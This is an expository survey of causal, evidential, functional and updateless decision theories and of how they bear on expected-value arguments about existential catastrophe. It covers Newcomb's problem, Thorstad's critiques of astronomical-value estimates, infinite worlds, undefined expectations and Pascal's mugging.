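# Noncausal decision theories in expected-value arguments about extreme catastrophes

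## The argument in outline and the decision theories it uses

A noncausal decision theory is a theory of rational choice on which outcomes that a decision does not cause can count for or against it. Philosophers developed these theories to address puzzles such as Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but the theories also apply to choices about existential catastrophes, which would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its future potential. Arguments about these catastrophes often multiply a very small probability by a very large value. On a noncausal theory, this calculation can also include things the choice does not cause, such as what other people who reason like the decision-maker will do.

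Suppose a foundation has money for one grant. A health grant would save 1,000 lives for certain. An extinction-risk grant would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion (10^-12). Estimates of the future population differ enormously, but if 10^16 people will live in the future provided humanity survives, the extinction-risk grant is worth 10^16 × 10^-12 = 10,000 lives in expectation, ten times as much as the health grant.

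The 10,000 is a difference between two expected values. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(A) = P(O₁ if A) × V(O₁) + P(O₂ if A) × V(O₂) + …

Let p be the chance of extinction without the grant. The expected number of future lives is (1 − p) × 10^16 without the grant and (1 − p + 10^-12) × 10^16 with it. The difference between them does not depend on p, so the foundation needs to know only how much the grant changes the chance of extinction. The two grants would tie if the change were 1 in 10^13. A foundation that ranks options by expected value alone is risk neutral, and it makes the extinction-risk grant even though the money will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

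### Two readings of "if"

The dispute between decision theories is mostly about the "if" in the formula's phrase "O₁ if A", though everyone agrees that it cannot be left out. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student notices that she will have more fun if she does not study, whether she passes her exam or fails it, and concludes that she should not study. She is mistaken because she ignores the difference that studying makes to her chances of passing. Suppose passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she did not, while failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without, studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, which is higher than the 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

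Studying both causes passing and is evidence of passing, so the student need not ask which of these the "if" refers to. But one event can be evidence of another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will too, because it suggests the coin favours heads, but it has no influence on the next toss.

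Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that options should be compared by how good the world would probably be, given that one takes them. Its followers read the "if" as an ordinary conditional probability:

Evidential expected value of A = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

Σ means the sum over all outcomes O. P(O | A), the probability of O given A, equals P(O and A) divided by P(A). It reflects any correlation between A and O, whether or not A causes O.

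Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that options should be compared by what they would cause. Its followers replace the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

Causal expected value of A = Σ P(A > O) × V(O)

Here A > O means "if I did A, O would follow". Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They called the evidential quantity "value", meaning an act's value as news, and the causal quantity "utility", meaning how effective the act is in getting what one wants.

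The probability P(A > O) in the counterfactual formula may not exist, because there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if somebody had tossed it. Lewis's version of CDT avoids this problem by using dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full description of how the things one cares about depend causally on what one does. The causal expected value of A is then Σ P(K) × V(K and A). P(K) is not conditional on A, so a follower of CDT, unlike a follower of EDT, never lets a choice change her estimate of how the world is arranged, only her estimate of what the choice will bring about.

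### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard case in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box whose contents she can't see. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both.

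| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The causal calculation uses two dependency hypotheses, that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever she does. Let p be her probability that it is full. Taking only the opaque box has a causal expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes has a causal expected value of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

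Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, calculate the evidential expected values for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Given that the agent takes only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so on EDT she takes only the opaque box.

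EDT would still recommend taking one box if the predictor were much less accurate than this. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, taking one box has the higher evidential value when that accuracy exceeds 1/2 + 1,000 / (2 × 1,000,000), which is 50.05%. The threshold is so low because the prize that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the prize that does not. The same ratio matters in arguments about extinction, where the prize is so large that a very weak correlation can dominate the expected value.

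Philosophers have disagreed for over fifty years about which choice is right. Those who take one box point out that people who do so tend to get the million. Those who take both reply that the million is already either in the box or not, and that giving up the $1,000 cannot change that.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Now let the other player be an exact psychological copy of the agent, sitting in another room and reasoning through the same considerations in the same way. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent receives:

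| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These numbers are the same as those in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis made the point more generally in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, where he described a prisoner's dilemma of this kind as "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner".

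Under CDT, the agent defects. Her choice doesn't affect what happens in the other room, so she gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever she believes about the copy. The copy reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. Under EDT, she cooperates. If she cooperates, she can be certain that the copy does too, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 to her, compared with $1,000 for defecting.

Exact copies are rare, but evidential reasoning also applies when another agent is only likely to make the same choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example with two prisoners, in which the partner is 80% likely to choose as the agent does. Each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. The agent's expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years given silence and 0.8 × 5 +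 0.2 × 0 = 4 years given confession, so an agent following EDT stays silent. With these prison terms, silence has the lower expected sentence only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to match the agent's choice. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in the Newcomb case, entirely because the payoffs differ.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to accommodate people who want to cooperate with a copy of themselves but think it a mistake to act for the sake of good news. Under FDT, one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

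Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when somebody enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same piece of arithmetic. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. In the same way, the choices of the agent and her copy both depend on the result of their shared way of reasoning. A good predictor's forecast depends on it too, because the predictor has worked through a model of the agent. If the two calculators also happen to be pink, repainting one would leave the other pink. FDT gives this sort of correlation no weight in a choice, whether it is a coincidence or the product of a shared background cause, but EDT may.

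The formula uses an operator written "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To compute the consequences of do(X = x), one sets the variable X to x in one's model of the world, updates everything that depends on X, and leaves the rest alone. A follower of CDT applies the operation to her physical act. A follower of FDT applies it to the output of her decision function:

Functional expected value of A = E[V | do(my decision function outputs A)]

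E[V | …] is the expected value under that supposition. In Newcomb's problem, the supposition changes the prediction along with the act, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same as under EDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli state the rule in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023): "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." The formula needs a map of what depends on the function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive one from observation.

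Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older. Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post of August 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong, before it had its name. On UDT one should follow the policy that looked best before one's observations came in. A policy is a complete plan, with an action for every observation the agent might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a calculation over policies f and possible histories of the world E:

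Value of policy f = Σ P(E if the agent implements f) × V(E)

The agent does this calculation once, without using any observation, and finds the policy with the highest total. When she observes something, she looks up what the policy prescribes for it.

UDT differs from both CDT and EDT in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in its box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If the agent sees the million, on CDT she takes both boxes, as in the original problem. On EDT she also takes both, because she already knows what the boxes contain and her choice is no longer evidence about it. On UDT she leaves the $1,000, because she compares policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, "leave the $1,000 if the million is there, otherwise take it" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while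 "always take both" is worth $11,000.

FDT gives the same result here. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to the fact that their formula for FDT does not condition on what the agent has observed, a feature they call updatelessness. The two theories overlap so much that for many purposes they can be treated as one family.

| | What the agent compares | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a copy | Transparent boxes, million in view |
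|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | What each option would cause | Both boxes | Defect | Both boxes |
| EDT | How good the world probably is, given each option | One box | Cooperate | Both boxes |
| FDT | What follows from each output of her decision procedure | One box | Cooperate | One box |
| UDT | How good each policy looked in advance | One box | Cooperate | One box |

In *Scientific American* in 1983, before FDT and UDT existed, Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation between people who merely think alike. He described "superrational" players, who assume that any other superrational player facing the same problem will reach the same answer. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, two such players will either both cooperate or both defect, so they cooperate, because that is better for both. The shared answer can also be a lottery. Hofstadter imagined 20 people who cannot confer, one of whom will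 win a billion dollars if exactly one of them sends a telegram. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none of them does, so each superrational player sends one with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one arrives. Hofstadter assumed that his players match each other perfectly, whereas EDT works with any degree of correlation and is therefore easier to apply to real people.

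Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two halves, with himself in one and an exact double in the other, and argued that he could "quasi-cause" whatever the double did. To get a bird killed in the other half, for example, he would only have to throw a stone at the matching bird in his own.

### Where noncausal dependence enters arguments about catastrophe

The foundation's calculation was entirely causal. The grant lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^12, and a follower of CDT can accept the figure of 10,000 lives without considering copies or predictors. Noncausal theories can change the calculation in three ways.

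Under noncausal decision theories, correlated agents can multiply the number of decisions that count. A correlated agent is one who is more likely to choose an option if you choose it, without your causing this. Suppose that a thousand foundations, including this one, face the same choice and are certain to choose alike. Given that this foundation makes the extinction-risk grant, the chance of extinction falls by about 1 in 10^9. Given that it makes the health grant, the thousand grants together save a million lives. The comparison becomes 10,000,000 expected lives against 1,000,000, which is still ten to one, but the probability of making a difference is a thousand times higher.

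A decision can also be evidence about whether humanity will survive. Perhaps species that take extinction seriously enough to pay for its prevention tend to be careful ones, which are more likely to survive for other reasons as well. Making the grant would then be evidence of survival apart from anything the grant achieves. If the probability of extinction were lower by 1 in 10^10 given the grant than without it, the evidential value of the grant would be 1,000,000 lives, a hundred times its causal value. FDT would count the additional value only if it depended on the foundation's way of deciding. The report *Anthropic Decision Theory* presents a relative of UDT and FDT for related questions about one's own place in history. It applies this theory to the doomsday argument, which infers from our early position among all the humans who might ever live that humanity will probably end soon.

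Other cases involve threats, and bargains made without contact. An agent who can predict what the foundation will do may find a threat worth making only if she expects the foundation to give in, so the foundation's policy matters before any threat arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT partly on the grounds that its followers resist extortion. Bargains without contact have the same structure as the dilemma with a copy. Two civilisations too far apart to exchange signals might each do something for the other's benefit, because each takes its own choice as a guide to the other's.

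### Which probabilities, and how to score a gamble

Two people who disagree about the foundation's choice may disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum, or they may agree on the probabilities and disagree about how to score a gamble given them. People often answer one of these questions with an argument about the other.

CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT differ over which probabilities to use when evaluating an action. In their usual forms, they all score actions by expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that rival decision theories do not differ about value at all but are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Risk neutrality and its rival, probability discounting, are views about scoring. Probability discounting treats outcomes below some very small probability as if they could not happen.

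Suppose the foundation's director ignores any chance below 1 in 10^10. As a follower of CDT, she accepts every number in the example but still makes the health grant, because 1 in 10^12 is below her threshold. If she switches to EDT and believes in the thousand matching foundations, the relevant chance rises to 1 in 10^9, which is above her threshold, so she makes the extinction-risk grant without changing how she scores gambles. A risk-neutral director would make the extinction-risk grant both before and after the switch.

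So an objection to tiny probabilities is no objection to EDT, and a refutation of EDT would leave the plain causal argument for the extinction-risk grant where it was. Keeping the questions apart is easier if one settles them in a fixed order:

1. Put a value on the catastrophe, and write down what the number counts. For the foundation it is 10^16 future lives, and the extinction-risk grant stays ahead as long as the true figure is above 10^15.
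2. Decide how to treat tiny chances. Anyone who means to discount them should fix the threshold now, before seeing which threshold would give a welcome answer.
3. Choose a rule for what depends on a decision. It helps to work out the causal figure first even if one favours a noncausal theory, because only then is it visible how much the noncausal part contributes.
4. Count the correlated decisions and estimate how strong each correlation is. Include anti-correlated agents, who are less likely to choose an option if you choose it, and apply the count to every option, the safe one too.
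5. Test the result. Change one number at a time to find where the verdict flips, then run the calculation again under a decision theory one does not hold.

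## Putting a value on a catastrophe

The foundation's figure of 10^16 future lives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and support one billion people throughout. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would be worth at least 10^8 human lives.

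He regarded this estimate as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If humanity spreads through the part of the universe it can still reach, his lower bound is 10^34 years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers, his lower bound is 10^54 years of subjective experience. The larger number depends on the assumptions that a computer can run a human mind and that a year of such a mind's life is worth as much as a year of ours. At a hundred years per life, the two estimates come to 10^32 and 10^52 lives, so the foundation's one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk would be worth 10^20 or 10^40 lives instead of 10,000. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* cites later, higher estimates from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* of at least 10^35 human lives, and at least 10^58 if digital persons are possible.

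These totals also depend on the ethical view that creating a happy person is good in the same way as saving one, and that the values of separate lives can be added together. Someone who sees no value in creating more people would count only the roughly eight billion already alive, and would value the foundation's extinction-risk grant at 0.008 lives.

### Risk that recurs every century

David Thorstad accepts the adding up for the sake of argument but disputes the rest of the calculation. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that Bostrom's multiplication works only for a change in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million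 centuries, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million. Yet many of the people who worry most about extinction put the risk this century at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. A "tiny" reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, including in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what a reduction in this century's risk alone would be worth, using a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

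V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r = 20%, this is 0.8v/0.2 = 4v. Suppose someone eliminates this century's risk but can't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity is certain to get through this century, which is worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, which are worth 4v. The total is 5v, so preventing extinction this century gains only v, the value of one more century.

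The gain is the same at any level of risk. If r is 2%, the future is worth 49v, and removing this century's risk raises it to 50v. A higher risk leaves more for a benefactor to remove, but it also shortens the future she would save, and the two effects cancel exactly. If she instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes her work less valuable. Lowering this century's risk by d is worth d × v/r, because v/r is the expected value of this century and everything after it, given that humanity survives this century.

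In the foundation's case, v is 10^9 lives, because Bostrom's scenario has a billion people living a hundred years each. With a 20% risk per century, v/r is 5 × 10^9 lives, so lowering this century's risk by one in a trillion is worth 0.005 lives, while the health grant saves 1,000. The two grants would tie if v/r were 10^15, which means a risk of one in a million per century.

Thorstad applies the same correction to estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who multiply the number of people a region could support by how long humanity might live there. He generously assumes that the population is at its maximum from the start.

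| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Lives without catastrophe | Expected lives, 20% risk per century | Expected lives, 0.1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^12 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^22 |
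| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^28 |

The bottom rows still look astronomical only because of that generous assumption. Settling the galaxy would take hundreds of centuries even at close to the speed of light, and with a 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 2 in 10 billion.

### Other risks and falling birth rates

Most projects address one kind of catastrophe, and people saved from it may still die in another. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the money would lower biological risk by 1% and that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 life-years, or a population of ten billion for a million years. One of their three methods for estimating the risk gave a cost of $18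 to $50 per life-year.

Thorstad keeps their other numbers but includes the rest of the extinction risk. If the total is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per life-year. If the money lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000, and even with a total risk of 1% per century it is $1,800 to $5,000. He compares these figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities.

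Thorstad's third objection concerns how many people there will be if humanity survives. Bostrom's figure and Greaves and MacAskill's figures depend on how many people a region can support, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. Fertility has fallen below the replacement rate in most rich countries and is falling in most others. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without any extinction risk. With 30 billion future lives, the foundation's extinction-risk grant is worth at most 0.03 lives.

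A projection over many centuries is uncertain. Groups with high fertility might eventually make up most of the population, for example, though Thorstad notes that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too. He also shows that slower growth matters in a much more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity begins to settle the stars within a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk beats spending it on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad changes only the speed of settlement, by having settlers spend a thousand years building up each new planet before they move on to the next star, five light years away. The risk then has to be below about 0.145% per century, almost ten times lower.

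### The time of perils

Removing this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. Once humanity reaches the safe period, its future is worth v × 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999v. The value of the future today is 0.8 × (v + 9,999v) = 8,000v. Removing this century's risk raises it to 10,000v, a gain of 2,000v instead of v.

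This result needs what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. The hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. For the gain to be very large, the dangerous period has to be short, and the later risk has to be extremely low and stay that way. *High risk, low reward* includes calculations of how much it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%:

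| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The length of the dangerous period matters so much because humanity has to survive all the other dangerous centuries too. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving Saturday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does about today's danger, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

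Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would lower the risk by a factor of thousands. If countries became more united, for instance, they would consider the harm that extinction does to everyone instead of only to their own citizens. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so for those countries the harm considered would grow by a factor of at most twenty.

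Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, while the people who estimate the risk at 20% worry mainly about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which is unlikely when each country would prefer others to pay. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

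Someone who doubts that the danger will pass can still find a large expected value in removing this century's risk, because an expected value averages over all the possibilities. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, removing this century's risk gains 0.01 × 2,000v + 0.99 × v, or about 21v. Nearly all of this comes from the hypothesis she thinks is probably false. To bring the gain close to v, she would need to be much more than 99% confident that the danger will not pass. Thorstad's arguments refute the claim that a high risk by itself makes prevention astronomically valuable, but they don't rule out that prevention has a very high expected value because of a small chance of a long and safe future.

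### Infinite worlds

So far, we have treated the value of the world as finite. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues note in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that several leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe. Astronomers have found no measurable curvature in space on the largest scales, and flat space goes on forever unless it loops back on itself. If space is infinite and matter fills it at about the same density everywhere, there are infinitely many planets and presumably infinitely many people. Many versions of cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, also imply that new regions of space will form forever.

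Simple totals then cannot rank the options. If infinitely many people elsewhere have good lives, the total value of the world is infinite whichever grant the foundation makes, and adding 10^16 lives leaves it infinite. If infinitely many people also have bad lives, the total is infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value.

Expansionism compares infinite worlds without using their totals. One picks a starting point, draws a sphere around it, adds up the value inside the sphere in each world, and lets the sphere grow. One world is better than another if, beyond some size of sphere, its sum inside the sphere stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Expected Catching Up extends this to choices under uncertainty by comparing the expected value inside the sphere given each option.

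For the foundation's original numbers, this gives the same answer as before. Once the sphere includes everything the two grants could affect, the expected value inside it is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 lives higher with the extinction-risk grant, and this difference stays the same as the sphere grows. We would expect a finite difference if, as Thorstad suggests, humans can affect only a finite region of space. On a noncausal theory, the difference might grow forever, because a larger sphere would contain more correlated agents.

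Expansionism conflicts with the Pareto principle, which holds that if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is better off in one of them, that world is better. Imagine an endless row of planets with one person on each. Infinitely many are happy, with welfare of 1, and infinitely many are miserable, with welfare of −1. In the first world, two happy people are followed by one miserable person, and this pattern repeats forever. Each group of three adds 1 to the total, so the total rises without limit as the region expands.

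In the second world, the same people are arranged in a different order, with one happy person followed by two miserable ones, repeating. Everyone is also slightly better off, so the happy people have 1.1 and the miserable people −0.9. Each group of three now adds 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the total falls without limit. Under Expansionism, the first world is better, although every person would prefer to live in the second.

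A defender of Expansionism can reply that value belongs to places, not people, but it is hard to see why the planet someone lives on should matter morally. Someone who keeps the Pareto principle has to give up ranking these worlds by region, and may then be unable to rank many infinite worlds. The conflict is less of a problem for the foundation's causal calculation, because neither grant rearranges infinitely many people.

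### When finite outcomes have no expected value

Setting infinite outcomes aside does not guarantee that the expected value exists. A standard example is the Pasadena game, in which one tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the outcome is worth 2. On the second toss it is worth −2, on the third 8/3, and on toss n it is worth 2^n/n, with the sign alternating. Every outcome is finite. Multiplying each value by its probability, 1/2^n, gives the series

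1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms sum to about 0.69 when added in this order. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, the same terms sum to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. There is no reason the order of the outcomes should matter, so the game has no expected value.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the future of humanity may be like this. He first considers the possibility that someone will one day play a Pasadena game with moral value at stake, but admits that we may know that nobody will. His main argument uses a model of the very distant future in which life exists in clusters too far apart to affect each other, since the expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies for good. In a given period, each cluster might die out, and it might also found a new one. Wilkinson assumes that founding a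 new cluster is at least as likely as dying out.

If the two chances are equal, the number of clusters in any given period has the same expected value forever. The expected amount of life, added up over unlimited time, is therefore infinite, even though the clusters are certain to die out eventually and the actual amount of life will be finite. Life might also be good or bad on average. Wilkinson begins by giving these equal probabilities, and represents the result with a simpler distribution that he calls the Aquila game:

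p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

Here p(v) is the probability density of a future with total value v, and a and b are positive constants. Very large values are improbable, but their probability falls too slowly to keep their contribution to the expected value finite. If one counts only good futures up to some limit, their contribution grows with the square root of the limit, so raising the limit a hundredfold makes it about ten times larger. Without a limit, the good futures contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

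Wilkinson responds to the objections that growth cannot continue forever and that a single disaster could destroy every cluster at once by saying that we don't know either of these things. Any probability above zero that his model is correct makes the expected value of the whole future undefined, whatever else might happen. It remains undefined even if good lives are more likely than bad ones, because the distribution is then lopsided but still has both infinities.

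If Wilkinson is right, someone who relies on expected value alone can't rank any two options, not even saving a child and doing nothing, because the expected value of the future is undefined either way. Wilkinson thinks this is absurd and looks for an extension of expected value theory that avoids it. One proposal, Relative Expectation Theory, lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and averages the differences between them. Under this theory, saving the child is better because it improves every outcome by the same amount. But the theory still fails when an option changes the probability that humanity survives, which is the case that matters most here.

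His own solution is Invariant Value Theory. One again lines up an option's outcomes from worst to best, and then leaves out the same small share of probability, ε, at each end. What remains has an ordinary expected value. The option's invariant value is the number that this approaches as ε shrinks to zero:

IV(O) = lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of v(P) dP

v(P) is the value of the outcome a fraction P of the way from worst to best. The Aquila game has an invariant value of 0, since its good and bad outcomes cancel at every step. For lopsided versions of the game, Wilkinson compares two options directly by taking the limit of the difference between them. Preventing extinction is then an improvement if the future is more likely to be good than bad, makes things worse if it is more likely to be bad, and makes no difference if the two are exactly balanced.

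One objection to this solution is that it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should never change which is better. Wilkinson replies that any theory satisfying Independence must violate some other very plausible condition. The choice to remove equal shares from both ends may also seem arbitrary, but he points out that only this choice always gives a symmetric gamble the value at its centre.

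The theory also makes the foundation's choice more extreme. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability of survival is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now. The health grant would be worth less even if it saved a billion lives and the other grant lowered the risk by only one in 10^100. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this consequence. He acknowledges that more complicated models of the future might defeat his theory too, which would be a strong argument for giving up risk neutrality.

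### A ceiling on value

An alternative is that value is bounded. Additional good lives then add less and less value, and the total never exceeds some ceiling. Similarly, additional bad lives subtract less and less, and the total never falls below some floor. Every option then has an expected value, whatever the distribution of outcomes, because every outcome's value lies between the floor and the ceiling. Wilkinson discusses a broader family of views in which very large gains and losses count for less than their full size. He objects that there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality, and that it is suspicious to choose an attitude to risk just because it makes a difficult calculation possible.

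The main drawback of a ceiling is that saving a life matters less when there are many other people. Suppose that n future lives are worth C × (1 − e^(−n/C)), where C is the ceiling. If C is 10^12, the extinction-risk grant is worth 10^12 × 10^-12 = 1 life. The health grant saves 1,000 people, but if humanity survives and 10^16 more people live, value is already at its ceiling and those 1,000 lives add practically nothing. They count at nearly full value only if humanity dies out, so if the risk of extinction is 20%, the health grant is worth about 200 lives.

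The health grant is still worth more with that ceiling. If C is 10^16 instead, the extinction-risk grant is worth more, at about 6,300 lives compared with about 500 for the health grant. If the ceiling applies to all the lives in an infinite universe, good lives elsewhere may already have brought the total as close to the ceiling as it can get, in which case neither grant is worth anything.

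## Whether a tiny chance of an enormous loss should decide a choice

If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, a large enough prize or loss can outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation, however improbable it is. Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, having some larger good with that probability would be better than having the sure good. Anyone who is risk neutral and puts no limit on value is committed to fanaticism. The main alternative that leaves value unlimited is probability discounting, which ignores tiny chances.

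### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against fanaticism is Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this arrow notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes tall, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

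The threat is almost certainly false, but it is hard to justify a probability low enough to make the expected loss small. Yudkowsky considers a mind that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler hypotheses are more likely. If the shortest computer program that expresses a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis starts with a probability of about 2^-K, so each additional bit halves it. But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Suppose the mugger adds a third arrow, which takes ten more bits to describe. The threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might do this calculation and act on it. He would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not say what was wrong with the calculation.

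In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) uses smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger offers Blaise Pascal a deal for the ten livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 − 1 = 99 days. Pascal is risk neutral and sets no limit on the value of happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

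Pascal may have erred by naming a probability before he heard what the mugger promised. Baumann (2009) argues in *Counting on numbers* that credence in a promise should fall as the promised amount grows. Pascal reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing him 100 livres and a much lower chance of bringing 20,000.

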